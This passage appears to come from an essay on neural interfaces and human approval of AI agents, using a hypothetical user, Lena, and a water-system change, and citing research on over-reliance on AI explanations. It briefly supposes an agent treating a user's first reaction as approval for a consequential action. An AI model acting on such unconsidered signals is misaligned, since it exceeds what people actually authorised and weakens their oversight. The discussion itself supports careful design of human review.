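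### Reactions and approval

A neural interface could also change how long Lena thinks before she approves something. In Bashkansky's scenario for 2027, an AI agent acts on its user's reactions while she reads its work. This would save time when the agent is choosing the colour of a chart, but when the choice is about the water supply, the agent could treat a first impression as a decision.

A reaction is more useful as an alarm that makes the system pause. But Lena's colleagues can conclude very little from the absence of an alarm, because a harmful proposal may look routine. Lena might notice the problem only half a minute later, when she remembers the old pipes.

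Writing doesn't guarantee careful thought either; people often accept a website's terms without reading them. Huang and colleagues review evidence that explaining an AI system's decisions often does little to stop people relying on it too much. Designs that make people think harder about the explanation can reduce over-reliance, and explanations work particularly well when users ask for them or when the system does something unexpected. These studies didn't compare brain signals with written approval, but they suggest a readable message helps most when the person has to do something with it. The water system could require Lena to name the pipes the extra pressure would affect before she can approve the change.
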